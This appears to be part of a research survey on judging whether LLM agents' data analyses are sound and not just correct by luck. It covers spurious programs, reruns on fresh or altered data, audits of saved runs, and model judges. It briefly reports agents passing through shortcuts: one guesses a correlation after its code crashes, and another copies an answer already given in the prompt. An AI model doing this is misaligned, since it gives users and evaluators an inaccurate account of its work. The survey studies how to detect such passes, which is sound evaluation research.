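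Two of their tasks show the problem in real programs. One asks which areas lack fire station coverage. The expert solution draws a zone of 2,500 meters around each station, while the models chose 500 to 1,000 meters and found uncovered areas three to five times as large. In a flood task, the expert counted land at or below −200 centimeters, while all six models used 0 as the cutoff. In both tasks, the models could have chosen every tool correctly and still given the wrong answer. Choosing the right values took professional knowledge, and the models had to guess, so a fair version of these questions would state the values.

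The 100% success rate also needs careful interpretation, because GISclaw's prompt included the benchmark's human-designed workflow. For the urban heat task, the workflow lists steps such as interpolating the temperatures, selecting older residents and combining the results by census block. The model still had to choose the functions, parameters and coordinate systems, but an expert had already divided the problem into steps. The result therefore measures how well a model implements a plan more than how well it makes one, much like TS-Reasoner's results with a solved example in the prompt.

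Han and colleagues defend giving the model a workflow as realistic, since an analyst who delegates a job would often sketch the steps. In their tests, DeepSeek completed 48 of the 50 tasks without the workflow and 47 with it, so it didn't need the hint to reach the end of a task.

DeepSeek's success rate fell slightly with the workflow, but the workflow may still matter because "success" here is a loose standard. A third of the single-agent maps scored 2 or lower out of 5 for task completion. On a composite score that includes quality, the workflow raised DeepSeek's average by 0.114. The composite is 40% success, 30% output accuracy, and 30% similarity to the expert's code and reasoning. Since success fell, the other two parts must have risen by about 0.20 on average. Some of that rise may reflect better analysis, and some may only reflect closer resemblance to the expert's steps, which were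 in the prompt. Reporting the change in output accuracy separately would show how much the analysis improved.

### When to grade the plan

Grading the plan makes sense when a request has no unique answer, as in much of the m&m's benchmark. Even then, graders should treat the reference plan as one of several acceptable plans, and people should read a sample of the rejected plans.

Another reason to grade the choice of tools is that running the program can be impractical. One spatial join in GISAgentBench, over 939,821 address points, took 44 minutes, and some tools charge for every call or change data that other people use. A plan check takes a fraction of a second and could screen out programs that lack an essential step, but the GeoAgentBench results show that a good plan score is no substitute for running the program.

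The strongest case for grading the choice of tools is that it helps diagnose failures. If every failed program on TS-Reasoner's weather questions matched the four-line reference, including its arguments, the researchers would know to improve the detector or the threshold rule, not the planner. If the failed programs lacked the calibration step, they would know to improve the planner instead.

Plan scores are least suitable for comparing systems that use different tools. The free-code models in TSAIA never call TS-Reasoner's operators, so their tool F1 against an operator plan would be 0 no matter how good their analysis was.

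For questions with a checkable answer, an evaluator can grade the output first and then test the program against a few rules about its data, without requiring particular tools. For the weather question, one rule could be that the threshold must come from the normal readings and be on the same scale as the values it is compared with. The program with its own threshold rule and the one with reordered steps both pass. The program that calibrates on raw temperatures fails because it compares a threshold in degrees with anomaly scores.

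## Correct answers from unsound analysis

A planner that marks the top 5 percent of hours as anomalous gets a perfect F1 score if the series happens to contain that many anomalies. Its answer is an unsound success, meaning it passes even though the analysis is wrong for the question. Researchers encountered the same problem earlier in semantic parsing, the task of turning questions in ordinary language into programs.

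### Spurious programs

Questions with answers are cheaper to collect than questions with correct programs, so researchers often train semantic parsers on answers alone. The training software must then search for programs that produce the right answer. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) call a program spurious if it is incorrect but happens to output the correct result.

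Suppose a table lists five power stations by opening date, and the question is which one has the largest output. If the newest station is also the largest, a program that returns the last row gets the answer right. A parser trained on this success may write the same program for other tables. Guu and colleagues reduce the risk by adding random exploration to the search for programs and spreading probability more evenly across the programs that give the right answer.

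A richer programming language allows more spurious programs, which reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) allowed more kinds of program and raised the share of answerable questions in a set about web tables from 53.5% to 76%, but the number of spurious programs also grew greatly. Free-form Python probably allows more spurious programs than a toolbox of 57 operators, since it offers many more ways to reach an answer by accident.

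### One program, two series

Suppose a shop owner asks whether daily changes in advertising spending and sales move together, move in opposite directions or show no link. The planner passes both series to an operator that calculates their correlation, which runs from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always together). This gives a reliable answer only if neither series has a trend, but here both rise all week.

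| Series | Six days of data | Correlation with spending | Correlation of daily changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 | – | – |
| Sales, original data | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sales, fresh data | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 0.98 | −1.00 |

Spending rises by 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2. In the original data, sales rise by the same amounts, so "together" is correct. In the fresh data, sales rise by 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, so spending rises more on the days when sales rise less. The program still returns "together" because the shared upward trend outweighs these daily differences.

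A sound program would calculate the daily changes first and correlate those. On the original data, it returns the same label as the unsound program, so an evaluator that receives only the label cannot tell the two apart.

### How many passes are unsound

Bayes' rule gives the share of unsound analyses among the answers that pass. Let *s* be the share of questions on which the analysis is sound, *a* the chance that a sound analysis passes, and *g* the chance that an unsound one passes. Then:

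unsound share of passes = (1 − *s*) × *g* / (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *g*)

Suppose a system analyzes 60% of the questions soundly and always passes those, while its unsound analyses amount to random guesses.

| Form of the answer | Chance that a guess passes | Success rate | Unsound share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| One of four options | 25% | 70% | 14% |
| One of ten options | 10% | 64% | 6% |
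| Five links among 12 pairs, all correct | 1 in 792 | 60% | 0.1% |

The number of options matters only because it affects *g*, which a loose success test can also raise. An array of 219 anomaly labels has an enormous number of possible values, but labeling every hour anomalous passes TSAIA's test whenever the series has an anomaly. If *g* were 100%, 40% of this system's passes would be unsound.

### Coding agents on two benchmarks

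In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) looked directly for unsound reasoning. They tested two open-weight models on 746 questions from TimeSeriesExam and one of them on 2,000 questions from TSFU, a benchmark that covers features such as trends and volatility. All the questions are multiple choice. A direct agent reads the numbers in its prompt, a code agent can access the data only through Python, and a hybrid agent can do both.

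Random guessing would score 40.1% on the exam and 29.3% on TSFU. The table gives each agent's accuracy and, in brackets, the share of its correct answers that would be due to luck if every sound analysis were marked correct and every other answer were a random guess.

| Agent | Exam, gpt-oss-120b | Exam, Qwen3-Next-80B | TSFU, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 65.3% (36%) | 63.5% (38%) | 55.6% (33%) |
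| Code | 70.4% (28%) | 56.4% (52%) | 63.0% (24%) |
| Hybrid | 78.0% (19%) | 68.1% (31%) | 65.6% (22%) |

Even the best agents got 22% of the exam and 34% of TSFU wrong. The bracketed figures are rough, since a sound analysis can still give a wrong answer because of a slip, and a bad method can do better or worse than chance. But they suggest that luck matters far more for the weakest agent than for the strongest.

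To examine the reasoning, Rechtorík and colleagues gave a model judge the full record of each run and a questionnaire about strategy and mistakes. It judged the strategy unsuitable in 33% of direct answers, against about 10% for the agents with code. For these agents, a poor method within a suitable strategy was more common, occurring in 24% of the code agent's answers and 19% of the hybrid's. In one case, the agent measured the period of a square wave by counting sign changes. The changes stopped halfway through the series, but the agent treated the first half as representative of the whole.

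The questionnaire covers both right and wrong answers so that it can catch right conclusions from faulty reasoning. The published error rates don't separate right answers from wrong ones, but some rates are high enough to prove that some right answers had faulty reasoning. Direct agents were right 59% of the time, and the judge found insufficient evidence behind 47% of their answers. Those figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% of all their answers, or about one in ten of the correct ones, were right without enough evidence.

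Correct answers without sufficient evidence are more common in the 6.4% of cases where the code agent based its answer on something other than code. The agent was right in 42% of these cases and lacked sufficient evidence in 92%, so at least a third of the answers were correct but unsupported. In one printed example, the question is whether two series have a positive correlation, a negative one or none. After its code crashes repeatedly, the agent decides to "assume that the correlation is positive". The example appears to mark that option as correct, in which case the guess passed.

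The paper gives one direct count of correct answers from unsound analysis. Of 1,147 direct answers judged to use an unsuitable strategy, 88% were wrong, which leaves about 138 correct answers, or 7% of the direct agents' correct answers. This count may be too low, because the judge's prompt included the correct answer, which may have made the judge less likely to fault the method when an answer was right. If unsuitable strategies succeeded as often as guesses do, about 34% of the time across the two benchmarks, there would be roughly 520 correct answers alongside the 1,009 wrong ones. Unsuitable strategies may instead do worse than guessing, as the researchers believe. Rerunning the judge without the correct answer would help decide between these explanations.

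### TimeSage-MT's process checks

TimeSage-MT, the benchmark of conversations about a dataset, scores the process separately from the outcome. Kong and colleagues average up to five outcome marks: correct numbers, correct facts about the data, working code, quality of analysis and, on the hardest tasks, quality of the decision. A model judge gives the last two. They score the process with 28 checks grouped into nine capabilities, such as choosing suitable tools, setting parameters and building on earlier results. Fixed rules decide 26 checks, and a model judge decides the other two.

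The tasks have four levels: open exploration (level 1), linked analyses (level 2), synthesis for a particular field (level 3) and a full decision (level 4). The table shows outcome scores out of 100 on a subset of 100 tasks. The skill library contains 226 ready-made analysis routines, and the full pipeline adds fixed stages for planning, validation and reporting.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All levels | All levels, Qwen3.5 122B |
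|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 20.7 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 15.0 | 17.6 |
| Python code | 47.6 | 34.3 | 37.0 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 37.2 |
| Code and skill library | 53.9 | 37.5 | 43.6 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 37.6 |
| Full TimeSage pipeline | 48.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 41.5 | 38.2 |

Every column except the last shows results for GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the gain from code is automatic, because a direct answer contains no program and so gets zero on the working-code mark. Without that mark, the gap between the first two systems at level 1 shrinks from 27 points to 9.

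Kong and colleagues compared six Python-writing models on all 240 tasks. Scores for all six fell by 11 to 14 points between levels 1 and 2 and changed much less after that. The next table shows their outcome scores alongside three process marks and the mark for correct numbers.

| Model | Outcome | Expected tools | Order of steps | Parameters | Correct numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 40.5 | 48.5 | 99.5 | 20.1 | 18.2 |
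| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 99.5 | 19.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 39.5 | 42.9 | 98.5 | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 37.3 | 53.1 | 99.5 | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.4 | 49.5 | 99.8 | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2 | 52.2 | 94.1 | 19.3 | 15.3 |

The three models that score highest for using the expected tools have the three lowest outcome scores. This tool-use score resembles tool F1 and has the same weakness, although it accepts some substitutes. Every model scores nearly perfectly for order, but fewer than a fifth of the numbers are right, so the order score is almost useless for judging whether an analysis is good. The parameter scores follow the outcomes more closely, but they all lie within one point of each other.

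Kong and colleagues suggest that a high outcome score with a low process score can indicate a shortcut or "lucky agreement with the gold answer". Counting such cases requires both scores for each task, but the paper reports process scores only as averages for each model. The loose link between plan coverage and success in individual GISAgentBench runs shows that averages can't replace that count. Kong and colleagues release a trace of every run, so other researchers could count these cases.

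### Rerunning the program on fresh data

Database researchers already rerun programs on different data to catch those that gave the right answer by luck. Suppose the question is which weather stations recorded more than 30 degrees, and a model's query selects those that recorded 30 degrees or more. This query returns the correct answer on any database in which no station recorded exactly 30, so the error can only show up on a database in which one did.

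Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generate a large number of random databases and keep a small set that exercises as much of the reference query as possible. They then run the model's query and the reference query on each database in the set and compare the results, a measure they call test-suite accuracy. It is an upper bound on true accuracy, because a wrong query could still match the reference on every database. The measure made no mistakes on 100 examples they checked by hand. The Spider benchmark's usual metric rejected 2.5% of correct queries on average across 21 models, and 8.1% in the worst case.

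TS-Reasoner's programs suit this treatment well because they refer to the data by variable name. An evaluator can load new readings and run the same four lines without calling the language model again, and the template generator supplies the true labels. In the yes-or-no example above, requiring the right answer on three series instead of one would reduce the share of passes that come from unsound analysis from 25% to 8%, and requiring it on five would reduce that share to 2%.

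That calculation assumes that each series gives an unsound program a new chance to fail. The shop's correlation program is more likely to pass than the calculation suggests. If spending and sales rise in every dataset, and their daily changes also move together in nine datasets out of ten, the program has a 59% chance of passing five in a row.

Fresh data also don't help much if the success test is loose. A program that marks 11 of 219 hours as anomalous gets an F1 score of at most 0.43 on a series with 3 anomalies and 0.61 on one with 25, and both scores could pass TSAIA's test.

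Some sound programs would fail when rerun on data with a different sampling interval. A planner that finds a daily cycle in hourly data may correctly write a period of 24 into its program, but quarter-hourly data needs a period of 96. The evaluator should therefore keep the sampling interval fixed or let the planner write a new program for each series. The second option measures how often the planner gets the analysis right, but it doesn't test the program that originally passed.

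### Changing the data to expose a mistake

Random data may rarely expose a particular mistake. If the sound and unsound programs give different answers on only one series in 20, testing them on 20 new random series has a 64% chance of exposing the mistake. A designer who knows the mistake can build one series that exposes it.

For the shop's question, the designer can add a falling line to the original sales, starting at 20 and dropping by 3 a day. Sales become 22, 21, 19, 18, 16 and 15. The added line lowers every daily change by the same amount, so the correlation of the changes is still 1.00 and "together" is still correct. But the correlation between the sales and spending figures themselves changes from 1.00 to −0.98, so the unsound program now outputs "opposite".

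Pasupat and Liang did something similar for questions about tables. They generated fictitious versions of each table, asked crowd workers for the right answers on those, and discarded every program that gave a different answer. This ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs, but the rest gave the right answers on the fictitious tables too.

Changes to the data need care because they can also change the true answer. For example, adding a falling trend to sales data could change the correct answer to whether sales rose over the week. The test designer also has to anticipate the mistakes, and each change tests for only a few of them. Checking that the program's answer stays the same isn't enough, because the answer may be wrong both times. The weather program that calibrates on raw temperatures would wrongly label every hour normal in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

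### Checking assumptions as the program runs

An operator could also check the assumptions behind its calculation. A correlation operator could first check both series for a trend and return a warning to the planner if it finds one. A threshold calibrator could check whether the normal scores resemble a bell curve. These checks don't require the true answer, so both benchmarks and working systems could use them. The shop's program would trigger a warning even on the original data, where its label was correct.

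A program can break a statistical assumption and still get the right result. The three-standard-deviation rule assumes that anomaly scores follow a bell curve, so scores with a long upper tail violate it. But if a heatwave scores five times higher than any normal hour, the rule may still detect it. A grader that failed every program with a broken assumption would reject some useful programs.

The checks also make errors. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound program with five independent checks will trigger at least one warning 23% of the time. With only six days of data, a trend test could easily miss a real trend. Warnings are therefore more useful for choosing which passing programs a person should read than for deciding the grade.

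No operator can check whether the planner is addressing the right question. If the shop needs to know about daily changes and the planner requests the correlation of two weekly totals, every assumption may hold even though the result doesn't answer the shop's question.

### Auditing saved runs

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works from the records benchmarks already keep. The software regrades the saved output with the benchmark's own code, traces where each answer value came from, and compares the agent's final claim with the regraded result. It also runs the agent on the same task five times to see whether the score stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

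They applied this to five agents on each of two benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. The table shows how many recorded passes remain after each added check.

| Checks applied | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 180 |
| Regrading | 50 | 156 |
| Regrading and repeated runs | 34 | 90 |
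| All four | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |

The 77% of passes on Agents' Last Exam that failed the audit weren't all necessarily unsound. Ten of the 84 passes failed automatically because the auditors couldn't rerun the grader offline, and others failed because the agent didn't repeat its success. The closest figure to a count of unsound passes is 22 of the 84 (26%), for which the software found no legitimate source for the answer. In a clinical task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to compute a value but scored full marks with the one already stated in the prompt. In five more runs, it passed three times and scored zero twice.

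The tracing distinguishes values produced by executed code from values that the agent read, typed in directly or gave without any source. When Sediqin and colleagues planted the right answer in runs that the software had cleared, it caught 36 of the 38 cases where no code had produced the value, but only 2 of the 45 where executed code had written it.

The shop's correlation program would therefore pass the whole audit. Its label comes from executed code, the grader confirms it, the agent's claim of success is true, and repeated runs on the same data would give the same label. The audit shows that the agent did some work, but not whether its method was right.

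Checking the code can also penalize sound reasoning that doesn't appear in it. When Rechtorík and colleagues' hybrid agents didn't rely on code, they usually worked from the raw numbers and were right 59% of the time. To allow for this, Sediqin and colleagues ask a model judge whether the task required a computation before they mark a run as unsound.

The repeat check compares the five new runs with one another but not with the recorded score. One of the 19 trusted passes had a recorded score of 1.0, but all five repeats scored zero.

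### Limits of model judges

Most of these methods call on a model judge at some point, usually for the questions that fixed rules can't settle. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that errors in the stages of an evaluation compound. Caban gives the quality of the tasks, the realism of any simulated users and the reliability of the judgment a value between 0 and 1 each, and multiplies them:

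overall validity ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

With losses of 30%, 20% and 25%, the product is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a theorem, and its accuracy depends heavily on how the errors overlap. If the three values were the shares of tasks without each kind of fault, 70% of tasks would be free of faults if the faults overlapped as much as possible, but only 25% would be if they fell on entirely different tasks. The product assumes independence and lies between the two, so it is better read as a warning that small losses add up than as an upper limit.

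Caban's evidence about the judgment stage is more useful here. Raw agreement between a judge and a person can look high by chance, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa. It corrects for chance in the same way as the adjusted score for causal grids, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In one study Caban cites, two people agreed at a kappa of 0.84. Against the human labels, a single model judge reached 0.57, a group of three models 0.43, and a search for matching text 0.05. Of the 55 papers Caban surveyed, 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance.

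Rechtorík and colleagues chose their judge because it agreed with human labels 90.3% of the time on 36 examples. Two raters who each report a given problem in 15% of answers, roughly the average for coding agents in this study, would agree 74.5% of the time by chance. Agreement of 90.3% would then give a kappa of about 0.62. The two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.565 with each other, which suggests that people also find it hard to say when a method is wrong.

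In Caban's survey, Caban and three language models coded every paper independently. They agreed well on which statistic a paper had used, scoring 0.83 on a scale similar to kappa, but less well on whether the statistic suited the study's design, scoring only 0.54. Deciding whether a correlation suits a pair of trending series requires this second kind of judgment. The models also had to quote the sentence behind each code, and 8% to 10% of their quotations did not appear in the paper.

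Judges can reward an analysis for how well it reads. When Kong and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-Codex the skill library, the judge's mark for quality of analysis rose from 35 to 61, while the mark for correct numbers went from 17.8 to 17.3. With the full pipeline, the marks for correct numbers and facts improved, but the judge's mark for analysis fell to 41. The judge was GPT-5.4, from the same company as the model it was marking. The library may have improved the analysis in ways the mark for correct numbers doesn't measure, but better-organized prose would produce the same pattern.

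An explanation can also be consistent with its numbers and still be wrong. *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues) uses a model judge to compare a forecaster's reasoning with reference reasoning. The models scored well on whether their forecasts followed from their explanations, but poorly on whether their reasoning captured the actual trend and seasonal pattern.

Even a fairly accurate judge raises many false alarms when few passing answers are unsound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passing answers are unsound, and a judge flags 80% of them but also 10% of the sound ones. It flags 80 unsound and 90 sound answers, so more than half of its flags are wrong. Fixed rules are more consistent than a judge, but they can make the same mistake every time. Caban gives the example of a rule that checks for "Paris" in answers about the capital of France and accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

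### If a method keeps working

There is a reasonable case for ignoring soundness altogether. A power company whose load forecasts have been accurate for five years has good reason to keep its method, even if nobody can list its assumptions. People trust large pretrained forecasters such as Chronos mainly because of similar records of accuracy. On this view, an analysis that keeps giving right answers on fresh data needs no further justification, and a process check that rejects it only reflects someone's preference for certain statistical methods.

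This view is largely right for routine forecasting, because the true values arrive soon and the company can measure every error. But a flawed program can still have a clean record on fresh data. A program that fails on 5% of series has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 in a row, and one that fails only in heatwaves could pass thousands of series from mild years. A company that cares most about heatwaves would learn more from a few altered series than from another year of ordinary ones.

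For other questions, users never learn the true answers. A hospital that runs an anomaly detector on heart signals may learn which alarms were false, but not which abnormal beats the detector missed. A benchmark can test a program on labeled signals, but once the program is in use, the hospital has to rely on the method's assumptions still holding for its own patients.

Unsound analysis that gives correct answers is most clearly a problem when someone plans to act on them. Suppose a shop's manager always spends more on advertising before holidays, when customers would buy more anyway. A program that predicts sales from advertising spending will be accurate in each new year of data. But if the manager asks what would happen if the shop halved its advertising, the program will predict a large fall in sales, even if advertising has no effect. More years of data under the same spending policy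 would not reveal the mistake. The manager would have to vary the spending independently of the season, or the analyst would have to separate the effect of advertising from that of the season before answering.
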